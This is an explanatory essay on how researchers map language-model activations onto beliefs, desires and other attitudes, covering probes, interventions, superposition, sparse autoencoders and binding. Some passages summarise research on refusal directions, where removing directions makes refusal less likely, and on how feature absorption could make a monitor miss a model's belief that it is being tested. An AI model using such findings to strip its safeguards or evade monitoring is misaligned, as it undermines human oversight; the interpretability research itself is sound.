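# Mapping neural network activations onto beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes

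## What activations and propositional attitudes are

A propositional attitude is a stance towards something that can be true or false, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. People explain one another in these terms, and researchers now apply them to artificial neural networks, writing, for example, that a language model believes it is being tested or wants to finish its task. Some also point to an activation, a pattern of numbers inside the network, as the place where they think the belief or desire lies. Mapping activations onto propositional attitudes means inferring the attitude from the numbers and justifying that inference.

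A claim that certain activations correspond to a belief or desire can be doubted for two reasons. First, networks represent many things with the same numbers, which researchers call superposition, so a measurement meant for one thing may pick up another. Second, philosophers have never agreed on what makes a state, in a brain or a machine, a belief or a desire. Better instruments would help much more with the first problem than the second, so it matters how much of the doubt comes from each.

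### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the results change with every input. The list of results at one layer for one piece of input is an activation. In a language model the pieces are tokens (words or parts of words), and the activation for each token changes from layer to layer as the network mixes in information from the other tokens.

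Real activations have thousands of entries, but an invented layer with three is enough to show the method. Suppose a network has to supply a verb after "The dogs", and the activation at the last word is (2, 1, 5). After "The dog" it is (−1, −2, 4). Each list marks a point in a three-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space, here (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how far an activation extends along the line, multiply entry by entry and add:

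- "The dogs": 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2.0
- "The dog": −1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 = −2.2

If plurals generally have positive values along a direction and singulars have negative ones, a researcher may say that the direction stands for grammatical number. What a direction stands for is called a feature.

A researcher finds the numbers 0.6, 0.8 and 0 by training a probe. The researcher collects many sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and records the network's activations for each. Training adjusts the probe's numbers until the sign of the sum matches the label. The researcher then tests whether the sign still matches on sentences left out of the training. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the probe receives only the activations, not the sentences, so its success is evidence about the network.

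A probe's success is limited evidence, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. This is a greater concern with more powerful probes. In a blog post, Goedecke imagines using a model the size of GPT-4 to probe a toy model of 100 million parameters. The toy model fails questions about what one person believes about another's beliefs, but the probe may still find patterns in it that are too subtle for the toy model to be using. Success with a simple probe is more convincing because a simple probe can do less of the computation itself.

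An intervention can test whether the network uses the direction that a probe finds. Suppose we subtract four times the direction from the activation for "The dogs". The result is (−0.4, −2.2, 5), which scores −2.0 instead of 2.0, and the third entry is unchanged. If the network then writes "barks" where it would have written "bark", the amount along that direction affected its choice of verb. If nothing changes, the probe had probably found a direction that the network doesn't use to choose the verb. Millière and Buckner cite a real experiment of this kind by Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that its verbs agreed with their subjects less well.

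### Propositions and the attitudes people take to them

A belief needs a proposition as its object, and grammatical number is not a proposition. The recurring example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* is Galileo, who believed that the earth moves. He might have put it in Italian, but an English speaker can believe the same proposition, which is true if the earth moves and false if it does not. On one standard view, a proposition has concepts as its parts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, which contains the concept of the bridge. On another view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

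To believe that it will rain is to take that proposition as true. Credence is belief that comes in degrees, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks the chance is one in four. To desire rain is to want the proposition to be true. Desire also has a numerical version, utility, but Chalmers notes that utility has no obvious absolute scale, so it may only represent which of two outcomes somebody prefers. Intention goes beyond desire because it involves commitment. I can want both to stay in and to go out tonight, but once I intend to go out, I have more or less ruled out staying in. Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, list stability and coherence with one's other intentions among the characteristics of intention.

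Supposition differs from the other attitudes in that a person can suppose something without believing it or wanting it. For example, someone may suppose that it is raining, work out that the match would then be cancelled, and conclude that if it is raining, the match will be cancelled.

Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle have sorted most attitudes by direction of fit, a term unrelated to directions in activation space. Beliefs should match the world, while the world should come to match desires. Chalmers uses a thermostat as an example of a very simple system with a representation and a goal. Suppose it registers that the room is at 60 degrees and is set to 70. If the room is really at 65, the reading is wrong and should change. The setting is not wrong when the room is below 70, and the heating comes on to warm the room. Supposition does not fit easily into either category,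 since a person who supposes that it is raining on a dry day has made no mistake and has no unmet wish.

Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. I believe that Paris is the capital of France even when I am asleep. Philosophers call stored attitudes dispositional and currently active ones occurrent. Occurrent attitudes need not be conscious, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Chalmers suggests a rough counterpart in neural networks, in which occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. This fits the fact that weights persist between runs. It also fits an experiment he recounts by Meng and colleagues (2022), who adjusted the weights in a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower.

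But the split cannot be strict. A fact given at the start of a long prompt remains available in the activations of those early tokens, perhaps for thousands of words during which the model doesn't use it. That looks like storage, even though the weights haven't changed. "The model believes that it is being tested" is normally a claim about one conversation, so activations are the natural place to look for that belief. But not finding it there would not rule out a stored belief that the conversation had not triggered.

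### Why concepts are not enough

Interpretability, in Chalmers's broad sense, means explaining what AI systems are doing in terms a human can understand. Behavioural interpretability uses only inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the internals, and Chalmers divides it into two kinds. Algorithmic interpretability studies the procedure the network carries out, for instance by identifying the chain of components that copies a name from one sentence to the next. Representational interpretability studies what the internal states stand for.

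He then divides representational work into conceptual interpretability, the search for concepts such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, and propositional interpretability, the search for attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the bridge is large. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that correlated with mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This result is only conceptual, because the direction represents the bridge without representing any claim about it.

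Chalmers argues that we need to know which propositions a model represents and its attitudes towards them, not just which topics it represents. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so they don't identify the proposition. The attitude matters because a model that represents an earthquake or a war may believe that it has happened or may have it as a goal. He makes the same point about discrimination, where believing that lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from having those refusals as a goal.

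I think the second reason is deeper, and the first example partly depends on it. "Kill humans" is a command, so it already includes something like a goal. The corresponding proposition is that the system kills humans, and a model could represent that while predicting it, fearing it, or reading a novel about it. Even a perfect method for recovering propositions would not distinguish these cases.

Chalmers would like a thought log, a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. He gives a small example from chess, lightly paraphrased below.

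| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system wins this game |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | If it moves its queen to f8, it will win |
| Goal | It moves its queen to f8 |
| Action | It moves its queen to f8 |

The last two lines share a proposition, and only the attitude in the left-hand column distinguishes aiming at the move from making it. The third line makes sense only in light of the two above it. Chalmers proposes a further refinement, reason logging, that would record such links. Mechanism logging would add which internal parts were responsible. He does not claim that anyone can build all this now, partly because a full log might have no end, and he expects the work to take decades.

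In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined having every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Nobody has all the facts about a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, including every weight and activation. Lewis's puzzle therefore becomes a practical one for networks, but researchers still lack a rule for getting from the facts to the attitudes.

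### Information and use

Most proposed rules for what a state represents share two ingredients. Chalmers builds on both, as do Millière and Buckner. The first is information, meaning that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. Some neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a certain angle, which is a reason to say that they represent such edges. The second is use, meaning that a state represents cats, for example, if it leads the system to do things appropriate to cats, such as talking about them or seeking them out.

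Of the two tools in the toy example, probes test for information, which concerns what happens upstream of the state, and interventions test for use, which concerns what happens downstream. Neither information nor use seems to be enough alone. Chalmers reports that many people believe information works well for perception but badly for abstract matters like addition or democracy, where use does better but often leaves several interpretations open.

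A theory of representation must also explain how a state can be wrong, because a state that can't be wrong is hardly a representation at all. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is to say that the state represents what it has the function of responding to, where that function is set by evolution or, in a neural network, by training.

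Once we know what a state is for, errors become useful evidence. Suppose our invented network reads "The key to the cabinets" and wrongly continues with "are". The researcher finds a score of 1.5 along the direction for number, which is on the plural side. She then changes the score to −1.5, leaving the rest of the activation alone, and the network writes "is". Millière and Buckner would count this as evidence, though not proof, that the network had misrepresented the subject as plural. They insist that the theory must come before the test, because the researcher can't determine what the state was for from the numbers alone. Chalmers treats the possibility of misrepresentation more as something any good theory must allow for than as a further factor that determines content.

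Number is a property of the text, but most of the attitudes people care about concern the world. Training a network to predict the next token does not obviously give any of its internal states the function of tracking the world. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that later training can do this when human raters favour factually accurate answers, because it then selects internal states for helping to get the facts right. If they are correct, a network without eyes or a body could still represent that a door is open.

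Even if a state carries information about a war and shapes what the model writes about it, it may still be unclear whether the model believes there is a war or wants one. On the classic principle linking use to desire, a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. This helps, but it defines desire in terms of belief, so one can't finish identifying a system's desires before starting on its beliefs.

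### Attitudes without minds

Neural networks may have no beliefs or desires to identify. Many people hold that AI systems have none, because these are mental states and the systems have no minds, or because the systems lack something else that attitudes need, such as consciousness or understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. It allows that a mapping between a model's internal states and the world could make the model's words *about* things, but denies that this would show anything mental.

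Chalmers lowers the requirement by proposing "generalized" propositional attitudes, which play the explanatory role of beliefs and desires without requiring a mind. Engineers already speak of a system's models, goals and probabilities, and few object. The thermostat has attitudes in this generalized sense. Their objects can also be broader. For example, a mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate even though no sentence captures it. He expects researchers to refine the categories, and perhaps to replace belief and desire with something more exact. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds such terms useful for saying that the model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare,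 and notes that Chalmers offers them as a stipulation, not as a theory of belief.

This avoids the objection about minds. But if a thermostat has a goal, showing that a language model has one in the same sense is not much of a discovery. The planning and persistence that come with human goals would need separate evidence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. The intentions are modest, in that a speaker can have one without being able to put it into words. Appealing to generalized attitudes does not answer this argument, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model has even these modest intentions. Interpretationists, by contrast, would attribute attitudes to a system whenever doing so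 best explains its behaviour. Chalmers suspects that there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which one deserves the name are partly verbal. Even if he is right, anyone who says that a model believes something still has to say which notion they mean and what would count against the claim.

To test a claim such as "the model believes that it is being tested", researchers follow roughly this order. They first have to separate the relevant direction from others that overlap with it, and then find which proposition, if any, the activation represents. Next they test whether the state behaves like a belief, a desire or another attitude to the same proposition, such as supposition. They can then try to express the activation as a sentence and check the sentence against what the model does. Finally, they decide whether a propositional account explains the model better than a conceptual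 or an algorithmic one.

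## Separating directions that overlap

A layer whose activations have 10,000 entries has room for at most 10,000 directions at right angles to one another. A language model has to represent far more people, places, phrases and ideas than that. Superposition lets a network store the extra features along overlapping directions, but it causes some confusion between them.

### How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

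In the simplest case, two features share one dimension. Suppose a network has a single number in which to record whether a text is in French and whether it contains computer code. Each is true of 5% of texts, independently of the other. The network adds +1 for French and −1 for code. One later unit detects French by responding only to positive numbers, and another detects code by responding only to negative ones. The scheme fails for the one text in 400 that is in French and contains code, because +1 and −1 cancel and neither unit responds. If the network recorded only French, it would miss the code in one text in 20.

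*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses a case like this to show how much the result depends on the probe. The later units discard numbers with the wrong sign. A probe that only multiplies and adds can't do that, and it accounts for at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare both are. So a low score from such a probe does not show that the network lacks the feature.

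Most current work on superposition starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. In one series, the networks compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were rarely absent, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of the inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions with little reconstruction error because they seldom occur together and interfere with each other.

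In these small networks, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Researchers usually assume that the activations of large language models work in roughly the same way, though they have also found features that don't fit a single line. For example, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found the days of the week arranged in a circle in two language models.

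### One desire or two beliefs

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 60 degrees apart. The labels are invented.

| Angle | Direction | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | Believes that the door is open |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | Desires that the door be shut |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | Believes that it is cold outside |

Adding the first and third directions gives (1 − 0.5, 0 + 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is the second direction. A researcher who finds the activation (0.5, 0.87) could therefore report either that the network desires that the door be shut, or that it believes both that the door is open and that it is cold outside. All three directions at half strength also add up to (0.5, 0.87), as do infinitely many other mixtures.

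Measuring along each direction doesn't help, because the scores are 0.5, 1 and 0.5 whichever reading is right. A more powerful probe wouldn't help either, since it would receive the same two numbers in every case.

Interventions on this layer also fail, because the later layers receive only these two numbers and so do the same thing whether the network started from one desire or from two beliefs. If nothing else in the network preserved the difference, only the history of the activation could favour one reading over the other. In a real language model, the difference may survive in the activations of other tokens, and a researcher can also look at earlier layers to see what produced the sum. Both are worth checking before concluding that there is no answer to which reading is right.

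### Ambiguity at three levels

In the unpublished draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov argues that overlap undermines claims about beliefs and desires more than it undermines claims about concepts. Someone looking for concepts only has to identify the concepts, while someone looking for attitudes must also identify the proposition and the attitude to it. Tsvetkov holds that overlapping directions create ambiguity at each of these levels and that the possible readings multiply.

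The number of possible readings grows quickly as ambiguities combine. Suppose overlap leaves three candidates for the subject of a proposition (the guard, the cook or the driver), three for the relation (locked, opened or painted) and three for the object (the door, the gate or the van). These combine into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 propositions. If the network might believe, desire, intend or suppose any of them, one activation has 27 × 4 = 108 possible readings.

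A researcher can choose among the 108 hypotheses by answering four questions, each with at most four possible answers, instead of testing the hypotheses one by one. But each question adds a chance of error. If she gets each one right nine times in ten, and her mistakes are independent, she gets the whole reading right only about two times in three. On the fourth question, overlapping directions can obscure the attitude only if the network stores attitudes along directions. Otherwise, the factor of four from this question isn't due to overlap.

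Tsvetkov also asks what sort of mapping could connect a network's states to its attitudes, and doubts that it is as simple as a separate direction for each attitude. Some findings seem to fit such a one-to-one mapping. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported one for whether a statement is true. But Tsvetkov argues that, because of superposition, a direction associated with refusal may be associated with other things too.

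That would make the mapping one-to-many, as in the example of the door. Tsvetkov supports this possibility partly by pointing to polysemantic neurons, which are single units that respond to several unrelated features. But these are weaker evidence than they appear, because a unit can respond to several features even when each feature has its own distinct direction. Shi and colleagues describe two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two units of a layer. Both units respond to both features, yet the features don't interfere, and a researcher who measures along those directions can separate them perfectly.

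A many-to-many mapping would be messier still, and refusal is again the example. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that more than one direction controls refusal. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures, in any non-negative proportions, also control refusal. The mixtures form a cone, which in two dimensions is a quarter of the plane, and the researchers found cones of several dimensions. Adding any direction inside a cone made refusal more likely, and removing it made refusal less likely while leaving the model's answers to ordinary requests largely unchanged.

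Tsvetkov suggests that each direction in a cone may hold part of the information for many attitudes, and that each attitude is spread over many directions. The cones show only that many directions can have one effect. This is a problem for anyone who wants a separate direction for each attitude, but not for someone who only wants to know which attitude a given activation indicates. If every activation in a region indicates the same attitude, the region works as well as a line. Similarly, people's brains presumably differ in how they store the belief that Paris is in France, but few would conclude that people do not share that belief. It would be more damaging if the same activation went with several attitudes. As evidence for this, Tsvetkov relies on work by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found perpendicular directions that seem to correspond to different kinds of refusal, such as citing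 a policy or speaking as a responsible assistant. This may show that different directions favour different reasons for refusing, but it does not show that one activation has several contents at once. Whether a refusal expresses a desire at all is a separate question.

### Beliefs that share the same weights

Philosophers made a version of this argument long before language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to judge propositions true or false, then trained another on the same propositions plus one more. Each network stored all its propositions in the same weights, with no weight or group of weights belonging to a single proposition. The weights of the two networks differed throughout.

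They thought this conflicted with how people ordinarily talk about beliefs, as separate states with separate effects. Someone may have two beliefs that each give her a reason to go to the office, but go because of only one of them. In a network where every weight contributes to every answer, it is hard to see what would make it true that one stored proposition produced an answer and another did not. Stich later summarised their claim as the view that certain connectionist models of belief are incompatible with the common-sense conception of propositional attitudes. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs as ordinarily conceived.

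A network with only two weights is enough to show both the force of the argument and a gap in it. Suppose the network receives (0.6, 0.8) for "dogs bark" and (0.8, −0.6) for "cats bark". It multiplies the input by its weights, adds up the results and treats a positive total as true. With the weights (−0.2, 1.4), it gets both right:

- "Dogs bark": −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1
- "Cats bark": −0.2 × 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.6 = −1

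Neither weight is the belief that dogs bark, since both weights contribute to both answers. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from the weights leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The total for dogs falls to 0, so the network no longer gives an answer about dogs, while the total for cats is still −1. The two facts share both weights but can be separated because each has its own direction in the space of possible weights. An intervention can remove one and leave the other, which gives some meaning to the claim that one belief influenced the output and the other did not.

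This separation is perfect only because the two inputs are at right angles. In a network with more facts than weights, some directions must overlap, so removing one fact will disturb others. The 1990 argument therefore depends partly on how much the stored propositions interfere with one another, which could not be measured in large models at the time.

Other replies were philosophical. Frances Egan objected in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a theory can fail to vindicate our ordinary beliefs about something without showing them to be false. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate the common-sense picture of solid, medium-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs. Others argued that a network of this kind could supplement an explanation in terms of beliefs instead of competing with it. These replies defend beliefs against elimination but don't explain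 how to find one in a network, which work on superposition tries to do. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) relates superposition to the older connectionist idea that many units jointly represent each thing, and argues that understanding neural networks requires breaking such representations into independent components. Whether that is possible depends on how much the components interfere with one another.

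### How much confusion does overlap cause?

In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular. To calculate the overlap of two directions, we multiply them entry by entry and add the results, as we do when measuring an activation along a direction. The overlap is 1 for identical directions of length one and 0 for perpendicular ones. Shi and colleagues give the average squared overlap of random directions as one divided by the number of dimensions, so with 10,000 dimensions a typical overlap is about 0.01.

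Suppose 100 features are active at once, each with strength 1. A researcher who measures along the direction of one feature gets 1 from that feature and about 0.01, positive or negative, from each of the others. The contributions from the others largely cancel, so they typically add up to about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The signal is ten times as large as the noise, so the measurement is far less ambiguous than in the example with the door.

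The contributions could still add up to nearly 1, as much as the signal itself, if they all had the same sign, but this is unlikely. False alarms also become more common as the number of candidate features grows. If the researcher counts a feature as active when its score is above 0.5, noise alone will produce such a score about once in 3.5 million tries. With a million candidates, she can expect a false alarm in roughly one activation out of four, and with a billion, nearly 300 in every activation. Individual concepts might number in the millions, but combinations of a subject, a relation, an object and an attitude easily reach the billions. Tsvetkov's multiplication therefore does matter here if the network has a separate direction for every combination.

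The more serious qualification is that a trained network's directions aren't random. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which features that often occurred together ended up with similar directions. Believing a proposition and supposing it probably have much in common, so their directions may well overlap heavily. If the overlap is 0.8, a network that merely supposes that the door is open, with strength 1, will score 0.8 for believing it.

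The researcher can still separate the two directions if she knows both. She measures 0.8 for belief and 1 for supposition, and only supposition at strength 1 with no belief would produce those scores. Separating directions with this much overlap increases the typical error only from 0.1 to about 0.17. To find the directions, however, she needs examples in which the network supposes something without believing it, and she can't collect those without some way of telling supposition from belief.

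With three directions in two dimensions, knowing them all was still not enough. In such cases a researcher needs a further assumption, and the usual one is sparsity: of all the combinations that would produce the activation, choose the one with the fewest active features. The mathematics of sparse recovery shows when this leads to a unique answer. A result by Donoho and Elad (2003) guarantees that a combination is the only one so sparse if its number of active features is less than

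½ × (1 + 1 / largest overlap).

For the three directions, the largest overlap in either sense is 0.5, so the limit is ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5, and the guarantee covers only one active feature. If the network has only the desire that the door be shut, the sparsest reading is unique and correct. The sparsest reading is still that single desire if the network instead has the two beliefs, but then it is wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that no other reading is equally sparse, not that the correct reading is sparse.

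In larger spaces the same guarantee is very conservative, because it has to hold for the worst possible combination of features. Among a million random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.07, which guarantees a unique answer for only seven active features. Shi and colleagues report that, under stronger assumptions about how the directions are arranged, sparse recovery needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of active features. A single linear probe that has to work for every combination needs a number that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. The number of dimensions needed can therefore depend heavily on the method used to separate the features, even when the network stays the same.

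### Learning the directions with sparse autoencoders

All these calculations require a list of the directions. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so researchers estimate it, most often with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on many activations from the first. It has a dictionary of directions and is trained to reproduce each activation accurately as a sum of a few of them. To keep the sum short, researchers either penalize the total strength of the directions it uses or fix their number in advance. In the experiments described below, Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used a dictionary of 16,384 directions for the language model GPT-2 and allowed 64 of them for each activation.

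If this worked perfectly, the dictionary would list the model's features, and researchers could inspect them one at a time. It is less clear whether it would list beliefs. Tsvetkov notes that a concept may come up only once in a billion tokens, and a dictionary may need around a billion entries to capture it. There are many more attitudes than concepts. With 1,000 people, 100 relations, 1,000 objects and four kinds of attitude, a dictionary with an entry for every combination would need 400 million entries. A dictionary of the parts would need only 2,104, but researchers would then have to work out which parts belong together. Tsvetkov argues that autoencoders can't distinguish concepts that the network has joined into a proposition from concepts that are just active at the same time.

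Recent experiments have also found faults that affect single concepts. One is splitting, in which several narrow entries replace one feature. Makelov and colleagues (2025), in work that Shi and colleagues review, generated artificial data with two features in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 entries got a better combined score for accuracy and sparsity than the best dictionary of two, so the autoencoder's training objective can favour many entries even when the data has only two features. In GPT-2, the same researchers found a simple two-way distinction between positions in a sentence spread over at least ten entries, each active on a small and puzzling set of prompts. A researcher who treated each entry as a separate belief might therefore count one belief several times.

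Absorption has the opposite effect, making a feature seem absent when it is present. Suppose one feature is a model's belief that it is being tested, and another, which occurs only together with the first, is its belief that it is being tested on coding. During a coding test, the dictionary should use an entry for each. But if the coding-test entry also includes the direction for being tested in general, it can reproduce the same activation alone, with a lower penalty. The general entry is then inactive during coding tests, so anyone using it to monitor the model would wrongly conclude that the model did not believe it was being tested.

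The features in this example are invented, but Chanin and colleagues (2025) found the effect in the language model Gemma 2, as Shi and colleagues recount. One entry was active for words beginning with S, but not for "short". Another entry, which responded to "short", carried the information about its first letter. Removing this second entry made the model much worse at identifying the S, while removing any other entry hardly mattered. Across many dictionaries, the researchers estimated average absorption rates of up to about 35%, although these figures concern only first letters and depend on thresholds set by hand. Absorption can occur even without superposition, when the two features have perpendicular directions, because the sparsity penalty is enough to cause it. The dictionary can therefore add ambiguity even when the network's own features don't overlap.

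The dictionary also depends on the seed, the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. When each dictionary had about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way of breaking up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses. The proportion shared varies a great deal with the set-up. Leask and colleagues (2025) found close matches for 94% of the entries in two dictionaries of only 3,072 entries each.

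In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds, then counted how often each entry in one had a close match in the others. Many entries had a match nearly every time, while a smaller, unstable group almost never did. Removing the unstable entries affected the model's predictions less than removing the stable ones, and the effect was small even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable entries were also more superficial. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable entries, and mentioned phrases far less often.

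Together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. The runs differed in how they divided that region into directions. If an entry that seems to stand for some belief disappears when the autoencoder is retrained, a claim about that belief shouldn't depend on the entry, although a claim about the whole region might still hold.

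Labels are the weakest part of the process. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, an older language model, and asked whether they saw a pattern. People saw one 80% of the time for these units, 82% for randomly chosen directions, and 14% for random sets of sentences. A convincing description of what activates a direction is therefore poor evidence that the direction has any special role in the network. Automatic scores can mislead in a similar way. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting points and found that it did almost as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests, though not all.

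Training an autoencoder to reproduce activations also does not ensure that it finds what affects the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) identified the direction along which one layer's activations varied most. Disrupting this direction had no effect on the model's output after the first token, yet an ordinary autoencoder used 593 entries to represent it. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used only two.

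### If every direction were separate

If better instruments found a known direction for every feature in a model, each at right angles to the rest, the door example would have three dimensions. The activation would be (0, 1, 0) for the desire and (1, 0, 1) for the two beliefs, so nobody could confuse them. It would be clear which subject, relation and object were active among the 108 readings. An additional way of telling how the concepts fit together would then narrow the 27 propositions to one.

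Some interference could remain even then. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions at an early layer can change how strongly the network uses the other at a later layer. They proposed a stricter standard, which counts two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other's role unchanged. They still found several independent directions for refusal under this standard.

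The direction in the middle of the table stands for a desire only because the example stipulated it. In a real network, a researcher would find a direction that is active when doors are open on cold days and that makes the model more likely to close them. That direction might be a desire that the door be shut, a belief that it ought to be shut, or a prediction that somebody will shut it. The two beliefs in the example, that the door is open and that it is cold outside, would also lead a network to shut the door if it had a standing goal of keeping warm.

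To record attitudes in the thought log that Chalmers proposes, a researcher would need activations already labelled as beliefs, desires and suppositions. Getting labels is easy for grammatical number, because anyone who knows English can label the sentences. Without labels for the attitudes, the researcher could measure activations along each direction with perfect accuracy and still not know which attitude it represented, even if the directions were all perpendicular.

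## Finding which proposition is represented

Suppose a researcher has separated every direction in a network and knows that the concepts *three*, *two* and *greater than* are all active. As Tsvetkov points out, this list doesn't show whether the network represents that three is greater than two or that two is greater than three. Similarly, "Bob admires Alice" and "Alice admires Bob" give the same list, because it leaves out who plays which role. A list containing *not*, *door*, *locked*, *window* and *open* also doesn't show whether the door is not locked or the window is not open.

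The possibilities multiply as a text gets longer. If each country gets one person, there are two ways to place two people in two countries, but about 2.4 billion billion ways to place 20 people in 20 countries. To tell which arrangement is represented, the researcher needs to know about binding, meaning whatever marks represented things as belonging together.

### Settling a proposition and representing it

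*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to read facts rather than concepts from activations. It probed the language models BART and T5. Some of the texts listed the contents of several beakers and then described changes to them, and others came from a text adventure with chests, keys and doors. To test a fact, the researchers ran a sentence stating it, such as "The chest contains the key", through the language model. A probe then used the activations for that sentence and for the story to predict whether the fact was true. In the beaker texts, the probe had to identify a beaker's final contents using only the activations of the words that gave its initial contents. This was possible because, in BART and T5, the activations of early words can carry information from later ones.

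Probes of this kind had some success, but *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that tests based on the models' own predictions gave different results. The models were either not capturing the state of the world or not using it.

Tsvetkov also objects that a network can contain enough information to settle whether a proposition is true without representing the proposition. This objection would apply even if the models did use the information. Suppose a network's activations include the years in which Alice and Bob were born, 1990 and 1985. A probe can subtract one from the other to determine that Bob is older, although the network has never compared them. Similarly, a network might represent the chest and the key separately, and the probe might combine them. Tsvetkov makes the same criticism of a well-known study of a network trained on the board game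 Othello.

Interventions don't fully answer this objection. If disrupting the representation of the chest changes the model's answer about what the chest contains, the answer depends on that representation. But the model might still have learned only that certain features tend to occur together when the answer is yes.

### Content and tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found more direct evidence of binding. They proposed that the activation for a word such as "Bob" is the sum of a content vector representing Bob and a tag called a binding ID. Things that belong together have matching tags. Here is how this might work for "Bob lives in Peru. Alice lives in Laos", with invented numbers.

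| Word | Content | Tag | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Peru | (1, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 5, 1) |
| Alice | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (3, 2, −1) |
| Laos | (2, 4, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (2, 4, −1) |

To find where Bob lives, the network can multiply his tag by each country's tag. The result is 1 for Peru and −1 for Laos, so the answer is Peru. If we subtract 2 from the last entry for Peru and add 2 to the last entry for Laos, Laos matches Bob instead, even though the content of every word is unchanged.

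A real tag doesn't have an entry in the activation vector to itself, and the tag on a name differs from the matching tag on a country. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe individual tags, but they could estimate the difference between two by averaging the second country's activations over many texts and subtracting the first country's average. Because the countries varied from text to text, their content largely cancelled out, leaving the difference between the tags.

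They then used these differences to swap tags in a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. Each text placed two people in the capitals of two countries, and the model had to name one person's city. It answered correctly at least 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the tags on either the two countries or the two names, the model gave the original answer at most 3% of the time. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if all that matters is which name and country have matching tags. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

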